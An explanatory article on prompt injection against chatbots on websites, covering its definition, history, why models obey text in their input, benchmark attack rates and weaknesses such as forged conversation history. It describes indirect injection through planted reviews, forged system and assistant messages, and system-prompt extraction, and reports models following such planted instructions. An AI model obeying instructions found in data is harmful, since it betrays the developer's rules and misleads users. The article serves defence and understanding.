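# Prompt Injection as a Security Threat to Web Applications Built on Language Models

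## Language models in web applications and the meaning of prompt injection

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text, which lets it answer requests written in ordinary language. In a prompt injection attack on software that uses such a model, text from an untrusted source makes the model override the instructions of the application or its user. The text may arrive in a chat message, a web page, an email or a file. The attacker does not have to break into anything and often needs little technical skill, because the attack consists of ordinary sentences.

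Prompt injection concerns websites because many now pass visitors' text to a language model. A common example is a customer-service chatbot installed as a plugin, a ready-made add-on from another company. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of the public web for 17 of these plugins and found them on 10,417 sites in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025, including sites of universities, local governments and international airports. Of 200 sites they checked by hand, only 125 had a chatbot that answered.

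### One question in a web shop

An imaginary shop that sells outdoor clothing has a support chatbot much like the ones in that study. The developer has told the chatbot to be polite, talk only about the shop's products and orders, and never promise a discount. These standing instructions, called the system prompt, come at the start of everything the model receives. The chatbot can draw on the shop's product pages, including customer reviews, and look up an order by its number.

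A visitor types a question: is the blue rain jacket really waterproof, and has order 5120 shipped?

The browser sends this message in a web request. With seven of the 17 plugins, the ones for the WordPress publishing system, the request goes to the website's own server, which contacts the model's provider, and the site's owner pays for the answer. With the other ten, the request goes through the plugin's vendor. An ordinary web request has no link to the one before it, so the plugin also needs a way to keep track of the conversation. Some plugins store the earlier messages on a server. Eight of the 17 have the visitor's browser send part or all of the history back with every new message.

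Before the model receives the question, the application fetches material that might help, a step known as retrieval. Some weeks earlier, a scraper, a program that copies text from web pages, had copied the shop's product pages, and the application had stored the text as searchable fragments. Kaya and colleagues found that these scrapers mostly strip out the formatting and keep all the visible text, so the shop's own description of the jacket and a stranger's opinion of it are stored together. The application picks out the fragments that best match the question, such as a note on the fabric and two reviews from people who wore the jacket in the rain.

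Next, the application joins everything into one context, which is all the text the model receives before it answers. In the shop, that means the system prompt, the earlier messages, the fetched fragments and the new question. *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical design at the time, in which the application could simply paste the user's input into a gap in a prewritten sentence. Current interfaces label each message with a role: "system" for the developer, "user" for the visitor, "assistant" for the model's own earlier replies and "tool" for the results of outside functions.

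The fragments answer the part of the question about the jacket, but the context does not contain the shipping date. The model therefore produces a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a function and its inputs. Here, the function is the order lookup and the input is the number 5120. The model does not access the database itself. The shop's code reads the call, runs the lookup, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. The model then writes a reply telling the visitor that two buyers stayed dry in heavy rain and that the order left the warehouse on Tuesday. The application sends the reply to the browser, where a script places it in the chat window.

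An agent is a model that carries out a task over several steps by making tool calls, and the shop's chatbot is a very small one. The US standards institute NIST (2025) points out that applications may put a model's output straight into a web page or into a command that runs without human supervision. The output can therefore have effects outside the chat window.

### Direct and indirect injection

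When the model answers, its context contains text written by the developer, the visitor and two reviewers the shop doesn't know. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) present PIAtlas, a taxonomy of injection attacks. They write the context as $C = (s, u, d)$, where $s$ is the system prompt, $u$ is the user's message and $d$ is a set of data segments such as retrieved documents and tool call results. They also rank how much authority each part should have.

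| Part | In the shop | Who writes it | Intended authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$, system prompt | Rules on tone, topics and discounts | The developer | High |
| $u$, user message | The question about the jacket and the order | The visitor | Medium |
| $d$, data | Product text, reviews, the lookup result | The shop, its customers, its database | None |

The ranking summarizes several vendors' documents, and no standard defines it. Vendors disagree, for instance, about where to rank the model's own earlier replies, which have no separate place in the triple. By default, text from a part with less authority must not override an instruction from a part with more, however commanding the text sounds. "None" in the last row means that the model may use a review as information about a jacket but should never follow instructions in it.

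A prompt injection breaks that rule. The attacker writes text $x$, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction with high authority, and gets it into $u$ or a segment of $d$. The model then produces a response $R$ that violates the rules in $s$ or the user's intent in $u$. The injection is direct if $x$ is in the user's message and indirect if it is in the data.

Damianakis and Psounis complete the definition with a test, $\text{JUDGE}(R, O)$, which comes out true when the response achieves the attacker's objective $O$. The attacker looks for the text that makes

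$$\Pr[\text{JUDGE}(R, O) = \text{True}]$$

as large as possible. The formula contains a probability because models generate text with an element of chance, and the same injection can work on one try and fail on the next. This is why researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim in a given test, and seldom call an application simply safe or unsafe.

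In the shop, a direct injection comes from the visitor, who might tell the chatbot that the shop's rules no longer apply and ask for computer code. If the chatbot provides the code, it breaks the developer's rule about topics, and the shop pays for the computing.

In the indirect version, the attacker posts a review of the rain jacket instead of using the chat window. Among remarks about the zip, the attacker includes a sentence instructing the chatbot to send anyone who asks about rainwear to a different shop. A few days later, the visitor with order 5120 asks about the jacket. The chatbot retrieves the review because it matches the question, then recommends the competitor. The visitor has done nothing unusual and cannot tell where the advice came from. The review also remains stored, so the same text can be retrieved again for every later visitor with a similar question. Kaya and colleagues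 therefore call indirect injections against web chatbots persistent.

A false review is not in itself a prompt injection. If a reviewer falsely writes that the jacket leaks and the chatbot repeats it, the answer is wrong, but the model has used the review as data, as it should. Willison, a software developer who has followed the subject since 2022, accepted a similar distinction in August 2026. After a security researcher got a coding agent to run a planted file, Willison described the attack as a prompt injection. A reader objected that the model had never followed an instruction from the attacker's website, and Willison agreed. An injected instruction, for its part, can be innocent in itself and still have harmful effects. Kaya and colleagues note that even a request to print a number may do harm, depending on what the application does with the output.

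Some security specialists place the fault with developers instead. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C defines prompt injection as developers' practice of joining their own instructions to untrusted content in a single prompt, then treating the response as though a firm boundary had separated the two. By this definition, the shop is vulnerable as soon as it feeds reviews to its chatbot, even if nobody ever posts a malicious one. This definition is more useful to someone deciding what to build, while the PIAtlas definition is better suited to counting or classifying attacks.

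### How injection differs from jailbreaking

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, an attempt to make a model produce content that its maker trained it to refuse. Willison (2024) complained of seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking. Kaya and colleagues distinguish the two by the number of parties involved. A jailbreak involves the company that provides the model and a user who wants to get around its safeguards, while a prompt injection also involves the developer of the application, whose instructions the attacker overrides.

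If a visitor persuades the shop's chatbot to recommend a competitor, the attack is a prompt injection but not a jailbreak. It breaks only the developer's rule, since no model maker trains its model to refuse to name a clothing shop. Damianakis and Psounis use nearly the same example. In a pure jailbreak, by contrast, someone with direct access to a model and no system prompt might use a role-play trick to get instructions for something dangerous. The maker's safety training fails, but there are no application instructions to override. If the same person asks for those dangerous instructions in the shop's chat window, using a message that overrides both the rule about topics and the model's training, the attack is both an injection and a jailbreak. NIST describes this combination, in which an attacker injects a jailbreak to override a system prompt.

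Terminology varies. NIST uses "direct prompting attacks" for any attack by a system's main user, and counts jailbreaks as one kind. The distinction between jailbreaks and other direct attacks matters in practice to the owner of a shop. A model maker can train a model to refuse to help any customer with weapons, but can't train it to refuse to recommend a competitor, because price-comparison sites need it to do that. Only the application's own instructions make the request illegitimate, so protection depends on the model giving those instructions priority, or on limits that the developer builds around the model.

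### What is at stake

Security engineers usually classify harm as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NIST uses nearly the same categories for systems that generate text, with privacy in place of confidentiality.

A loss of confidentiality means someone obtains information they have no right to. In the shop, a visitor might get the chatbot to look up a stranger's order and reveal the name and address. Whether this works depends on the lookup function as much as on the model. If the function checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, the request fails no matter what input the model sends.

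Integrity suffers when the system produces what the attacker wants instead of doing its proper job. The planted review that sends shoppers to a competitor is an example. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) argue in *Not what you've signed up for* that such manipulation works on people partly because chatbots sound confident and appear impartial, so users may trust a summary more than the page it summarizes.

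A planted review could also attack availability by making the chatbot return nothing useful whenever someone asks about jackets. Greshake and colleagues list several such attacks, including blocking a single function and slowing the model down with a pointless task.

NIST adds a fourth aim, misuse, in which the attacker gets around restrictions the owner has put on the system. The visitor who gets free computer code from the shop's chatbot does this on a small scale.

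### The early history, 2022 and 2023

The AI security company Preamble made the first known report of the flaw privately. According to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), Preamble wrote to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 about a weakness it had found while using GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to classify text. OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour. Preamble made its report public on 22 September, after others had also found the problem. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), written for the security firm NCC Group, gives the same order of events and credits the report to Jon Cefalu of Preamble and the public disclosure to Riley Goodside.

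Goodside's examples, from 11 September 2022, used a translation task. The prompt asked GPT-3 to translate a text that contained an instruction to do something else, and GPT-3 followed that instruction instead, even when the prompt warned of such tricks. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. The phrase had already appeared in a tweet that May, but Willison's post made it popular. Willison saw the problem as more than a curiosity because companies were already building products by adding users' text to a prewritten prompt. One such product was a recruitment startup's Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work. Within days of Willison's post, users had made it reveal its instructions and issue threats against the president.

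In November 2022, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) followed these anecdotes with a systematic test in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. They built a framework for assembling attack prompts and studied two aims: "goal hijacking", which diverts the model to another task, and "prompt leaking", which makes it reveal its instructions. Simple handwritten inputs were enough to achieve both against GPT-3.

In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that the model reads, such as a web page. Until then, nearly everyone had pictured the attacker as the person typing. The researchers tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, a search assistant that ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open in a user's browser. They also built mock applications with access to search, email, an address book and a memory. Instructions hidden from human readers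 of a page steered Bing Chat, in most cases for the rest of the conversation. The researchers kept their test pages on their own machines so that the public would not encounter them. Their demonstrations established that the attack was possible on a real product, but they did not measure how often it worked. They found the effect much weaker in code completion inside larger programs.

In June 2023, Liu and colleagues reported the first test on a larger number of commercial products. They began by trying known techniques on ten applications and had only partial success, on two of them. Some applications treated the user's text as material to analyse rather than as a question, and others had strict input and output formats. The researchers then built HouYi, an automated tool that adapted its attacks to each application, and ran it against 36 applications. It succeeded on 31, and ten vendors,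 including the note-taking service Notion, confirmed the finding.

The paper reports this as a success rate of 86.1 percent, which is the share of applications on which at least one of up to five kinds of attack worked, not the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Once the tool had found a wording that worked, single attempts were also likely to succeed, and in 27 of the 31 applications every recorded attempt did. The 36 applications came from an online directory of popular AI tools, so the result is weak evidence about websites in general. Of the five applications on which every attack failed, three used models specialised for a narrow task instead of general-purpose ones, one processed the model's output heavily before showing it, and one combined a language model with a speech system. The paper does not attribute any of these five failures to a defence designed against injection.

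Models have changed a good deal since 2022, when Perez and Ribeiro found the more capable ones easier to attack. Damianakis and Psounis now describe vulnerability as depending more on a model's family and training than on its capability. In posts from 2026, Willison reports that AI companies' training against injection appears to be working. In one public challenge, people sent some 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and failed to extract its secret. In a July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 indirect injections succeeded against three newer Claude models inside the company's coding tool. Willison still advises against any system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage, since a cleverer attacker might succeed where thousands of attempts have failed. Also in July 2026, Ayush Paul showed that a prepared website could get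 Claude's ordinary chat service to reveal a user's name, home city and employer, a vulnerability that Anthropic has since fixed.

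## Why a model follows instructions placed in its input

### From text to the next token

The planted review diverted the shop's chatbot because of how a language model handles text, not because of a fault in the shop's code. Before the model runs, software splits the context into tokens, which are short units such as a word or part of a word, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. The system prompt, the visitor's question and the reviews become one long row of numbers from the same vocabulary.

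The model uses the whole row to compute, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next:

$$\Pr[t_{n+1} \mid t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_n]$$

The software repeatedly runs the model, picks one of the more likely next tokens and adds it to the end of the text until the reply is complete. It produces tool calls in the same way as ordinary sentences. The model's formula has no term for who wrote each token, so a stranger's review affects the output through the same computation as the developer's rules. Damianakis and Psounis attribute both the power of language models and their vulnerability to injection to the design choice to let any tokens in the context influence what the model does next.

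A model trained only to predict ordinary web text may continue a question with five more questions, because exam papers look like that. To make it follow instructions, developers add a second stage, called post-training, in which they train it on conversations where an assistant does what people ask, and reward helpful answers. Afterwards, a request in the model's context makes a compliant reply probable. An online shop's assistant depends on this tendency being general, since nobody could list in advance every way a customer might ask about a jacket. But the same tendency also applies to requests written in a product review that the model reads.

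Post-training also teaches the model what the role labels on messages mean. The provider's software turns each label into a special marker in the sequence of tokens, and the model learns from examples that it should usually obey text after a system marker and treat text after a tool marker as information. The provider can guarantee that the markers are in the right places, but how strongly they influence the model compared with the surrounding text depends on what the model has learned. Role markers therefore cannot enforce a boundary the way an operating system does, where the processor stops one program from writing into another's memory regardless of what the program contains.

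In 2024, Zverev and colleagues measured how well models separate instructions from data. They placed the same short instruction once in the part of a prompt meant for instructions and once in the part meant for data, and checked whether the model carried it out. A model that separated the two perfectly would follow it only in the first case. None of the models they tested came close to that, and the usual remedies, such as more careful prompts and extra training, either helped little or made the models less useful. Those models, which included GPT-4, are now outdated, so the result is weak evidence of how often current ones fail.

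### The comparison with SQL injection

For nearly thirty years, web developers have dealt with a similar confusion in SQL, the language applications use to send commands to a database. If the shop's order page builds a command by pasting a visitor's input between two quotation marks, the visitor can type another quotation mark to end the value early, and the database treats the rest of the input as part of the command. David C notes in the post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that one innocent-looking field can let an attacker read or change the entire database.

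The remedy is the parameterised query. The shop's code first sends the command with a placeholder where the order number will go:

`SELECT status FROM orders WHERE number = ?`

The database parses this text and determines what the command will do. It receives the visitor's input only after that, and substitutes it for the question mark as a value without parsing it. If a visitor types a database command into the field, the database searches for an order with that text as its number and finds none.

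Other old vulnerabilities have the same type of remedy. David C gives the example of a feature in ARM processors that tags memory by purpose and enforces the separation. In all these cases, the machine already handles commands and data differently, and the remedy enforces that difference.

A language model has no mechanism to support such a remedy. A developer can write a prompt with a gap for the review, much like the query above, but the model has no stage at which its instructions are fixed before the review arrives. It receives the filled-in prompt as one sequence of tokens and predicts from all of them. David C writes that there is only ever the "next token". Training a model to give instructions priority, marking the data as data and checking for injections beforehand all add a distinction between instructions and data on top of a technology that lacks one. David C still recommends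 some of this, since marking external text does make attacks harder.

The comparison also fails because a database and a chatbot use data differently. A database can store and compare an order number without interpreting it. A chatbot is useful only if the meaning of the review affects the answer, so the shop cannot block that effect without making the review useless to the chatbot.

### The confusable deputy

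David C therefore proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead of looking for an equivalent of SQL's parameterised query. A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its privileges on their behalf when they lack those privileges themselves. For example, an order lookup that can read every order might give a customer a neighbour's address on request. Developers can fix this by having the lookup check who is asking.

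With a model in between, an attack can succeed even when that check passes. When the planted review steers the chatbot, the logged-in customer is the victim, and any tool call the model makes has the customer's rights. The call doesn't record whose words caused it, because the model predicted it from the whole context. David C argues that a language model, unlike an ordinary confused deputy, cannot be repaired, so developers should assume an attacker can do anything that direct access to the model's tools would allow. A language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the risk that remains after its designers have limited those tools.

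### The ranking of sources

Developers have tried to make models harder to trick by training them to rank the sources of their input, an approach known as the instruction hierarchy. Damianakis and Psounis compiled a longer ranking that includes the simple one of system prompt, user and data.

| Authority | Text that has it | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Fixed rules and safety training from the model's maker | Refusing to help build a weapon |
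| Full | System prompt of the platform or provider | Any general rules the provider adds |
| High | Developer's prompt and most tool definitions | The rule against promising discounts |
| Medium | User's message and settings | The question about the jacket |
| Low or none, depending on the vendor | The model's earlier replies and working notes | The chatbot's previous answer |
| None | Tool results, retrieved documents, web pages, uploaded files, messages from other agents, automatically saved memories, text quoted in a user's message | Reviews and the result of the order lookup |

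Jailbreaks attack the top row, and prompt injections attack the ranking below it. Tool definitions written by the developer have high authority, but those that arrive through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, have none, because a stranger may have written them.

The last entry in the table is text quoted in a user's message. For example, if a customer pastes a courier's email into the chat and asks what it means, the question has medium authority and the email has none, but both follow the same user marker. The model has to infer from the wording which text is the customer's and which is the courier's. Markers can't separate the two unless someone labels the pasted text, and customers do not. The ranking also assumes that the application labels its messages accurately, which some website plugins fail to do.

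OpenAI teaches the ranking partly through adversarial training. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model, an automated attacker called GPT-Red produces malicious instructions, and OpenAI trains the model to resist them while still completing the legitimate task. Completing the task matters because a model could resist every attack by ignoring everything it reads.

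### Six ways to influence the outcome

An attacker who wants the chatbot to recommend a competitor can keep that request fixed and vary everything around it. In PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis classify these variations by describing the model's handling of an instruction as six decisions. They intend this as a simplified account of behaviour and don't claim that a model contains six separate stages.

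The model first has to read the text. Safety checks and adversarial training mostly cover plain, familiar language, but models can also read text in many other forms, so an attacker can use a form that these defenses don't cover. The model then attributes the text to a source, and post-training has taught it to rely on the format of the conversation to do so. Text that imitates this format may therefore gain authority it should not have.

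The model's third decision is whether the text is an instruction, and how it ranks against other instructions. Every injection targets this decision because it contains a request, and the simplest injections target only this one. Training then inclines the model to comply, because it learns from human writing, in which people yield to authority and urgency, and is also trained to be helpful.

A model's response to a request also depends on the situation in which the request appears, normally that of an assistant at work, and injected text can replace that situation with a different one. Finally, an attacker can try to dictate the form of the reply so that it leaves no room for a refusal. Each new token depends on those before it, so a reply that has begun to comply tends to continue that way.

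Damianakis and Psounis applied the scheme to 8,663 attack texts from public collections. Among the 4,663 from benchmarks, the median text used two of the six mechanisms, 77 percent used one or two, and none used more than five. They also checked 1,488 categories from 44 earlier classifications and found none that needed a seventh mechanism. A language model assigned the labels, which closely matched the first author's labels for a sample of 300 texts. So the categories can be applied consistently, though Damianakis and Psounis describe the choice of six as a heuristic that new attacks could overturn.

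Each mechanism needs its own countermeasure. For instance, marking retrieved text as data helps the model attribute it correctly, but does little to stop the model from complying when the text gives a persuasive reason. This is one explanation for why developers keep adding defences and no single one solves the problem.

### Whether a full fix is possible

Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement that prompt injection can be contained but not, in practice, solved. They count OpenAI and the National Cyber Security Centre among those who have said so publicly since late 2025. David C's post makes the claim with varying caution, saying in one place that injection "may never" be mitigated as fully as SQL injection and in another that the risk can't be mitigated. The argument has three premises of unequal strength.

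The models now in use lack a built-in boundary between instructions and data. David C limits this premise to "current" models, and the argument doesn't rule out a future design that carries data through a separate channel. Such a channel would not fully solve the problem, because people often want a model to follow directions it finds in a document. For example, a customer might paste in a washing guide and ask the chatbot to go through it for a particular jacket. Whether a sentence in the guide counts as a command then depends on what the customer wants, so it can't be decided by labeling the text in advance.

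David C infers from the missing boundary that learned behaviour cannot offer a guarantee. The number of possible inputs supports him. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about $10^{250}$ texts of just 50 tokens, and no testing programme could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. But they add that effective attacks are unevenly distributed among these texts and follow a fairly small number of strategies. Even in two public attack competitions, only about 2 percent of the distinct texts people submitted worked. Because attacks share strategies, a model that learns to resist one strategy may also resist many texts it was never trained on. Testing therefore cannot prove a model safe, but the number of possible texts does not show that the model will fail.

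The argument also assumes that attackers will find whatever gaps remain. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If attempts are independent and each has a 0.1 percent chance of success, a thousand attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since an injection that fails in one inbox will often fail in the next for the same reason. Many attempts in one place may attract attention, but an attacker can spread them out. Anthropic points out in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that one email can go to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises them.

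Together, the premises support the conclusion that no developer can currently guarantee resistance to injection. They do not establish how often attacks will succeed, which is the more pressing question for many websites. SQL injection was common even though a complete remedy existed. By David C's account, attacks peaked around 2010 because few sites had adopted the remedy, and only a decade of breaches led to better habits. Prompt injection might still become rare, even without a complete remedy.

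### How far training has lowered success rates

Some people at the AI companies think this has already begun. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Boris Cherny of Anthropic calling Claude Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet". The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* made a stronger claim in its headline, based on a test in which no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios.

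The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Strong attacks on Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on a single attempt and 63 percent of the time within a hundred. Rival models did worse, with attack success rates as high as 92 percent. Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. Citing its system card, VentureBeat reported that all attacks failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, however, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 percent of the time, or 57.1 percent with extra safeguards.

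By September 2026, the figures on fixed sets of attacks were much lower. The table shows the main results Anthropic and OpenAI published that month and the one comparable figure for a Google model, which comes from Anthropic's card.

| Model | What the test measured | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan's fixed attacks on coding, tool use and screen control | 0.1% on one attempt, 1.0% within 15 |
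| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | The same benchmark | 9.2% within 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated indirect injections | 0.21% per query |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Browser attacks developed against an older Claude model | 2.64%, or 0% with safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Screen control, with an attacker trained on the test cases | 0.07%, with or without safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Coding, with a stronger attacker trained on the test cases | 56.87%, or 12.80% with safeguards |

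The Gray Swan benchmark in the first two rows has 37 scenarios in which an attacker uses an injection to try to cause serious harm, such as leaking private data or moving money. Gray Swan took its 1,804 attacks from public competitions, choosing ones that worked on several models. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among the models from other companies, most of which had attack success rates between 24 and 53 percent within 15 attempts. Anthropic left out models that contestants had targeted directly, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than the rest. The Claude models ran without safeguards specific to injection, while the others may have had some.

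For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the share of queries on which the model withstood the attack rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. The share reached 99.99 percent on direct injections. These tests use GPT-Red, an automated attacker also used in the model's training, so they partly measure resistance to an attacker the model has already encountered. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests because recent models score too high on them for the results to be informative.

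Comparisons between companies are unreliable for other reasons. In 2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that the companies used different tests and published different kinds of documents. Meta, which releases its models for anyone to run, had no equivalent card.

One company's figures for the same model can change between reports. In July, The Decoder reported a 2.0 percent success rate within 15 attempts for attacks on Opus 5 in Gray Swan's benchmark. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8 percent for the same model, in a comparison that included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The perfect browser score also did not fully hold on a set of 110 browser environments, where 2.09 percent of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded with the safeguards off and none with them on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus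 5.5 reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that in some circumstances the newer model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions.

The last row of the table is the most useful for the dispute over whether prompt injection can be fully fixed. For the coding test, Gray Swan built a tool called Shade, which learns by trial and error to produce attacks for 40 scenarios and then makes 200 attempts at each. The first version succeeded in 2.68 percent of attempts against Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Against the same model in the same scenarios, it succeeded in 90.93 percent of attempts and at least once in every scenario. A low success rate for one attacker is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will resist another, as one would expect from David C's argument.

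This test deliberately favours the attacker, since few real attackers can practise on the exact task they mean to disrupt. Anthropic regards the result as a stress test rather than a forecast. Newer models show signs of improving even under these conditions. The Fable 5.1 system sends requests that look risky for cybersecurity to an older model, Opus 4.8, and every successful attack in the stronger coding test came through the older model's answers. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests and followed none of the injections, but the filter decided which requests reached it, so Fable 5.1 may not have seen the hardest ones. Users of the product get answers from both models, and even with the injection safeguards on, Shade found a successful attack in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

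## How an attacker's text reaches a website's chatbot

The model makers' test results apply only when an application labels its input correctly, so that a stranger's words never arrive under the system marker. Kaya and colleagues found that many ordinary websites do not meet this condition. Some of the plugins they studied let a visitor write messages with the developer's authority, and most mix the site's text with text from strangers.

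### How the researchers found the chatbots

Kaya and colleagues searched the WordPress plugin marketplace and got 116 results. They discarded plugins that had fewer than 50 installations, used no language model, or only wrote articles, and those they could not run locally or customise with a site's own content, which left seven. They found ten more, all commercial products that work on any site, through search engines and comparison articles.

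Each plugin leaves a recognisable trace in a page's HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display. The researchers looked for these traces in Common Crawl, a public archive whose August 2024 edition covers 38.3 million domains. They found the plugins on 10,417 sites in that edition and 17,474 in April 2025, an increase of 68 percent. About 1,200 of the April sites use one of two plugins for which the study gives no August figure. Without those sites, the increase is 56 percent.

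The August total is only 0.027 percent of the domains in the archive. It excludes larger customer-service systems such as Zendesk, which the researchers considered less prone to these flaws, and it includes sites whose chatbot no longer works. The researchers checked 200 sites and found 37 with a visible chatbot that didn't answer. Thirteen of those had used up their OpenAI quota, and two relied on a retired model. Owners who haven't noticed that their chatbot has stopped working probably won't notice if someone manipulates it.

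### The chat box

Anyone who can open the page can usually type in the chat box, and the model receives this text as a user message, which has medium authority. About 97 percent of the system prompts that Kaya and colleagues collected from live chatbots included a rule to refuse questions outside the chatbot's job.

Visitors have a reason to get around that rule, since the site's owner pays for the answers. The web hosting company Vercel describes a programming assistant called Chipotlai Max, which sends its users' requests to the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle. The project asks for help doing the same with the chatbots of Home Depot, Target and Starbucks.

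On 12 April 2026, traffic to the chatbot in Vercel's documentation rose to about ten times the normal level, peaking at 1,300 requests a minute. At that rate, the answers would have cost more than $10,000 a day. The requests came through many household internet connections, so limiting requests per address did little to stop them. Vercel says its bot detector stopped the traffic, but it sells that detector, which is a reason to trust this claim less than its account of the attack. Such traffic counts as prompt injection only if the sender has to override the developer's instructions to get an answer.

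Demand for free model access is growing quickly. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 513 open-source projects that turn free chatbot access into a service for other programs, 93 percent of them from 2026. About half of the projects use the free web versions of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen or ChatGPT, so the count is better evidence that people want free access than that a small shop is at risk.

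An outsider can sometimes exploit a chatbot without manipulating the model. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15241* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability listings of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a chatbot plugin for online shops. The plugin lacked an access check, so people without an account could send requests at the owner's expense. If the owner had turned on one optional feature, these outsiders could also retrieve content that the shop had indexed for its chatbot.

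Developers can also give a visitor's text too much authority by accident. For example, a site might let visitors choose a personality for its chatbot and paste the choice into the system prompt. A visitor who submits other text instead of an offered personality is then writing part of the developer's instructions. GitHub's documentation for CodeQL, its tool for finding flaws in source code, gives an example of this mistake and fixes it by accepting only choices that appear on a fixed list.

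### The conversation history

The same visitor can also add text to the conversation history, which the application may trust far more than a new message. Visitors can change anything their browser sends. None of the eight plugins that rely on the browser to return earlier messages checked whether the history matched the real conversation. About 8,000 sites used these plugins.

An attacker can therefore invent earlier parts of the conversation. Seven of the eight plugins accepted both fake assistant messages and fake system messages, while the eighth accepted only fake assistant messages. An attacker can use a fake assistant message to make it look as if the model has already agreed to something. Fake system messages carry the same marker as the developer's rules, so the model can't reliably distinguish between them.

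The site's owner is unlikely to notice the tampering, because the affected plugins' dashboards left out all system messages, real or forged, and displayed the chatbot's original greeting even when an attacker had replaced it.

Kaya and colleagues used this flaw to find out how owners configure their chatbots. They tried to obtain the system prompt on 300 randomly chosen sites with the most widely used plugin. A plain request worked on 1 percent of the sites, a forged system message on 56 percent and a forged assistant message on 55 percent. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of forgery, because only the forged messages used persuasive wording. In total, 219 chatbots, or 73 percent, revealed their prompts. Most of these prompts contained nothing sensitive, and 76 percent were minor variations on ready-made templates.

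The train operator Eurostar made a related mistake. Willing (2025) reports in *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* that the company had a filter that checked messages to its chatbot and attached a cryptographic signature to those it approved. The browser sent the whole chat history with each new message, but the server verified only the signature on the latest one. Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners altered earlier messages and got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt and the name of the underlying model.

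Donald did not obtain any other customer's data. According to TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats*, Eurostar had not connected its customer database to the chatbot. Willing writes that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing, but also quotes Donald as unsure whether Eurostar had fully fixed every issue. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) also calls the extent of the repairs unclear.

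Some people dispute that a forged history is a vulnerability. mldangelo, who works on Promptfoo, an open-source tool for testing language models against attacks, argues that a vulnerability requires a crossed security boundary and demonstrated harm. If a public help chatbot has no tools and no private data, a visitor who edits the history can only steer their own conversation. A leaked system prompt may not matter much either, since Anthropic publishes the ones for its Claude apps.

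This is a fair assessment of what Donald demonstrated at Eurostar, but a chatbot without tools can still run up a bill for its owner, as Vercel's experience suggests. Many website chatbots also now have tools. The most widely used plugin introduced them in February 2025, and by April Kaya and colleagues had found 144 chatbots with at least one switched on. Of these, 43 could search the web, and 42 had tools that the site's developers had defined for tasks such as tracking orders.

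The weakness also exists outside ready-made plugins. The AI SDK, Vercel's popular JavaScript library for building chatbots, sends the entire message history with each request by default, according to the database company Upstash. This is harmless if the server checks the history. But Aikido (2026), a security company, reports that versions of the library up to 6.0.169 silently accepted system messages in the conversation, so a developer who passed a visitor's messages straight to the library let the visitor override the site's instructions. Version 6.0.170 warns about system messages by default. In a later test release, Vercel's *ai@7.0.0-canary.149*, the library's agent component rejects them unless the developer allows them. Neither change stops a visitor from forging an assistant message.

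Storing the history on the server solves that problem, but the browser then has to identify its conversation, and the server has to check that the conversation belongs to that visitor. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12510* (2026) describes a failure to check ownership in AI Engine, a WordPress chatbot plugin. Before version 3.5.5, anyone with a basic account could read other users' private conversations and take over the records if the site had the discussions feature turned on.

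### Scraped pages, comments and reviews

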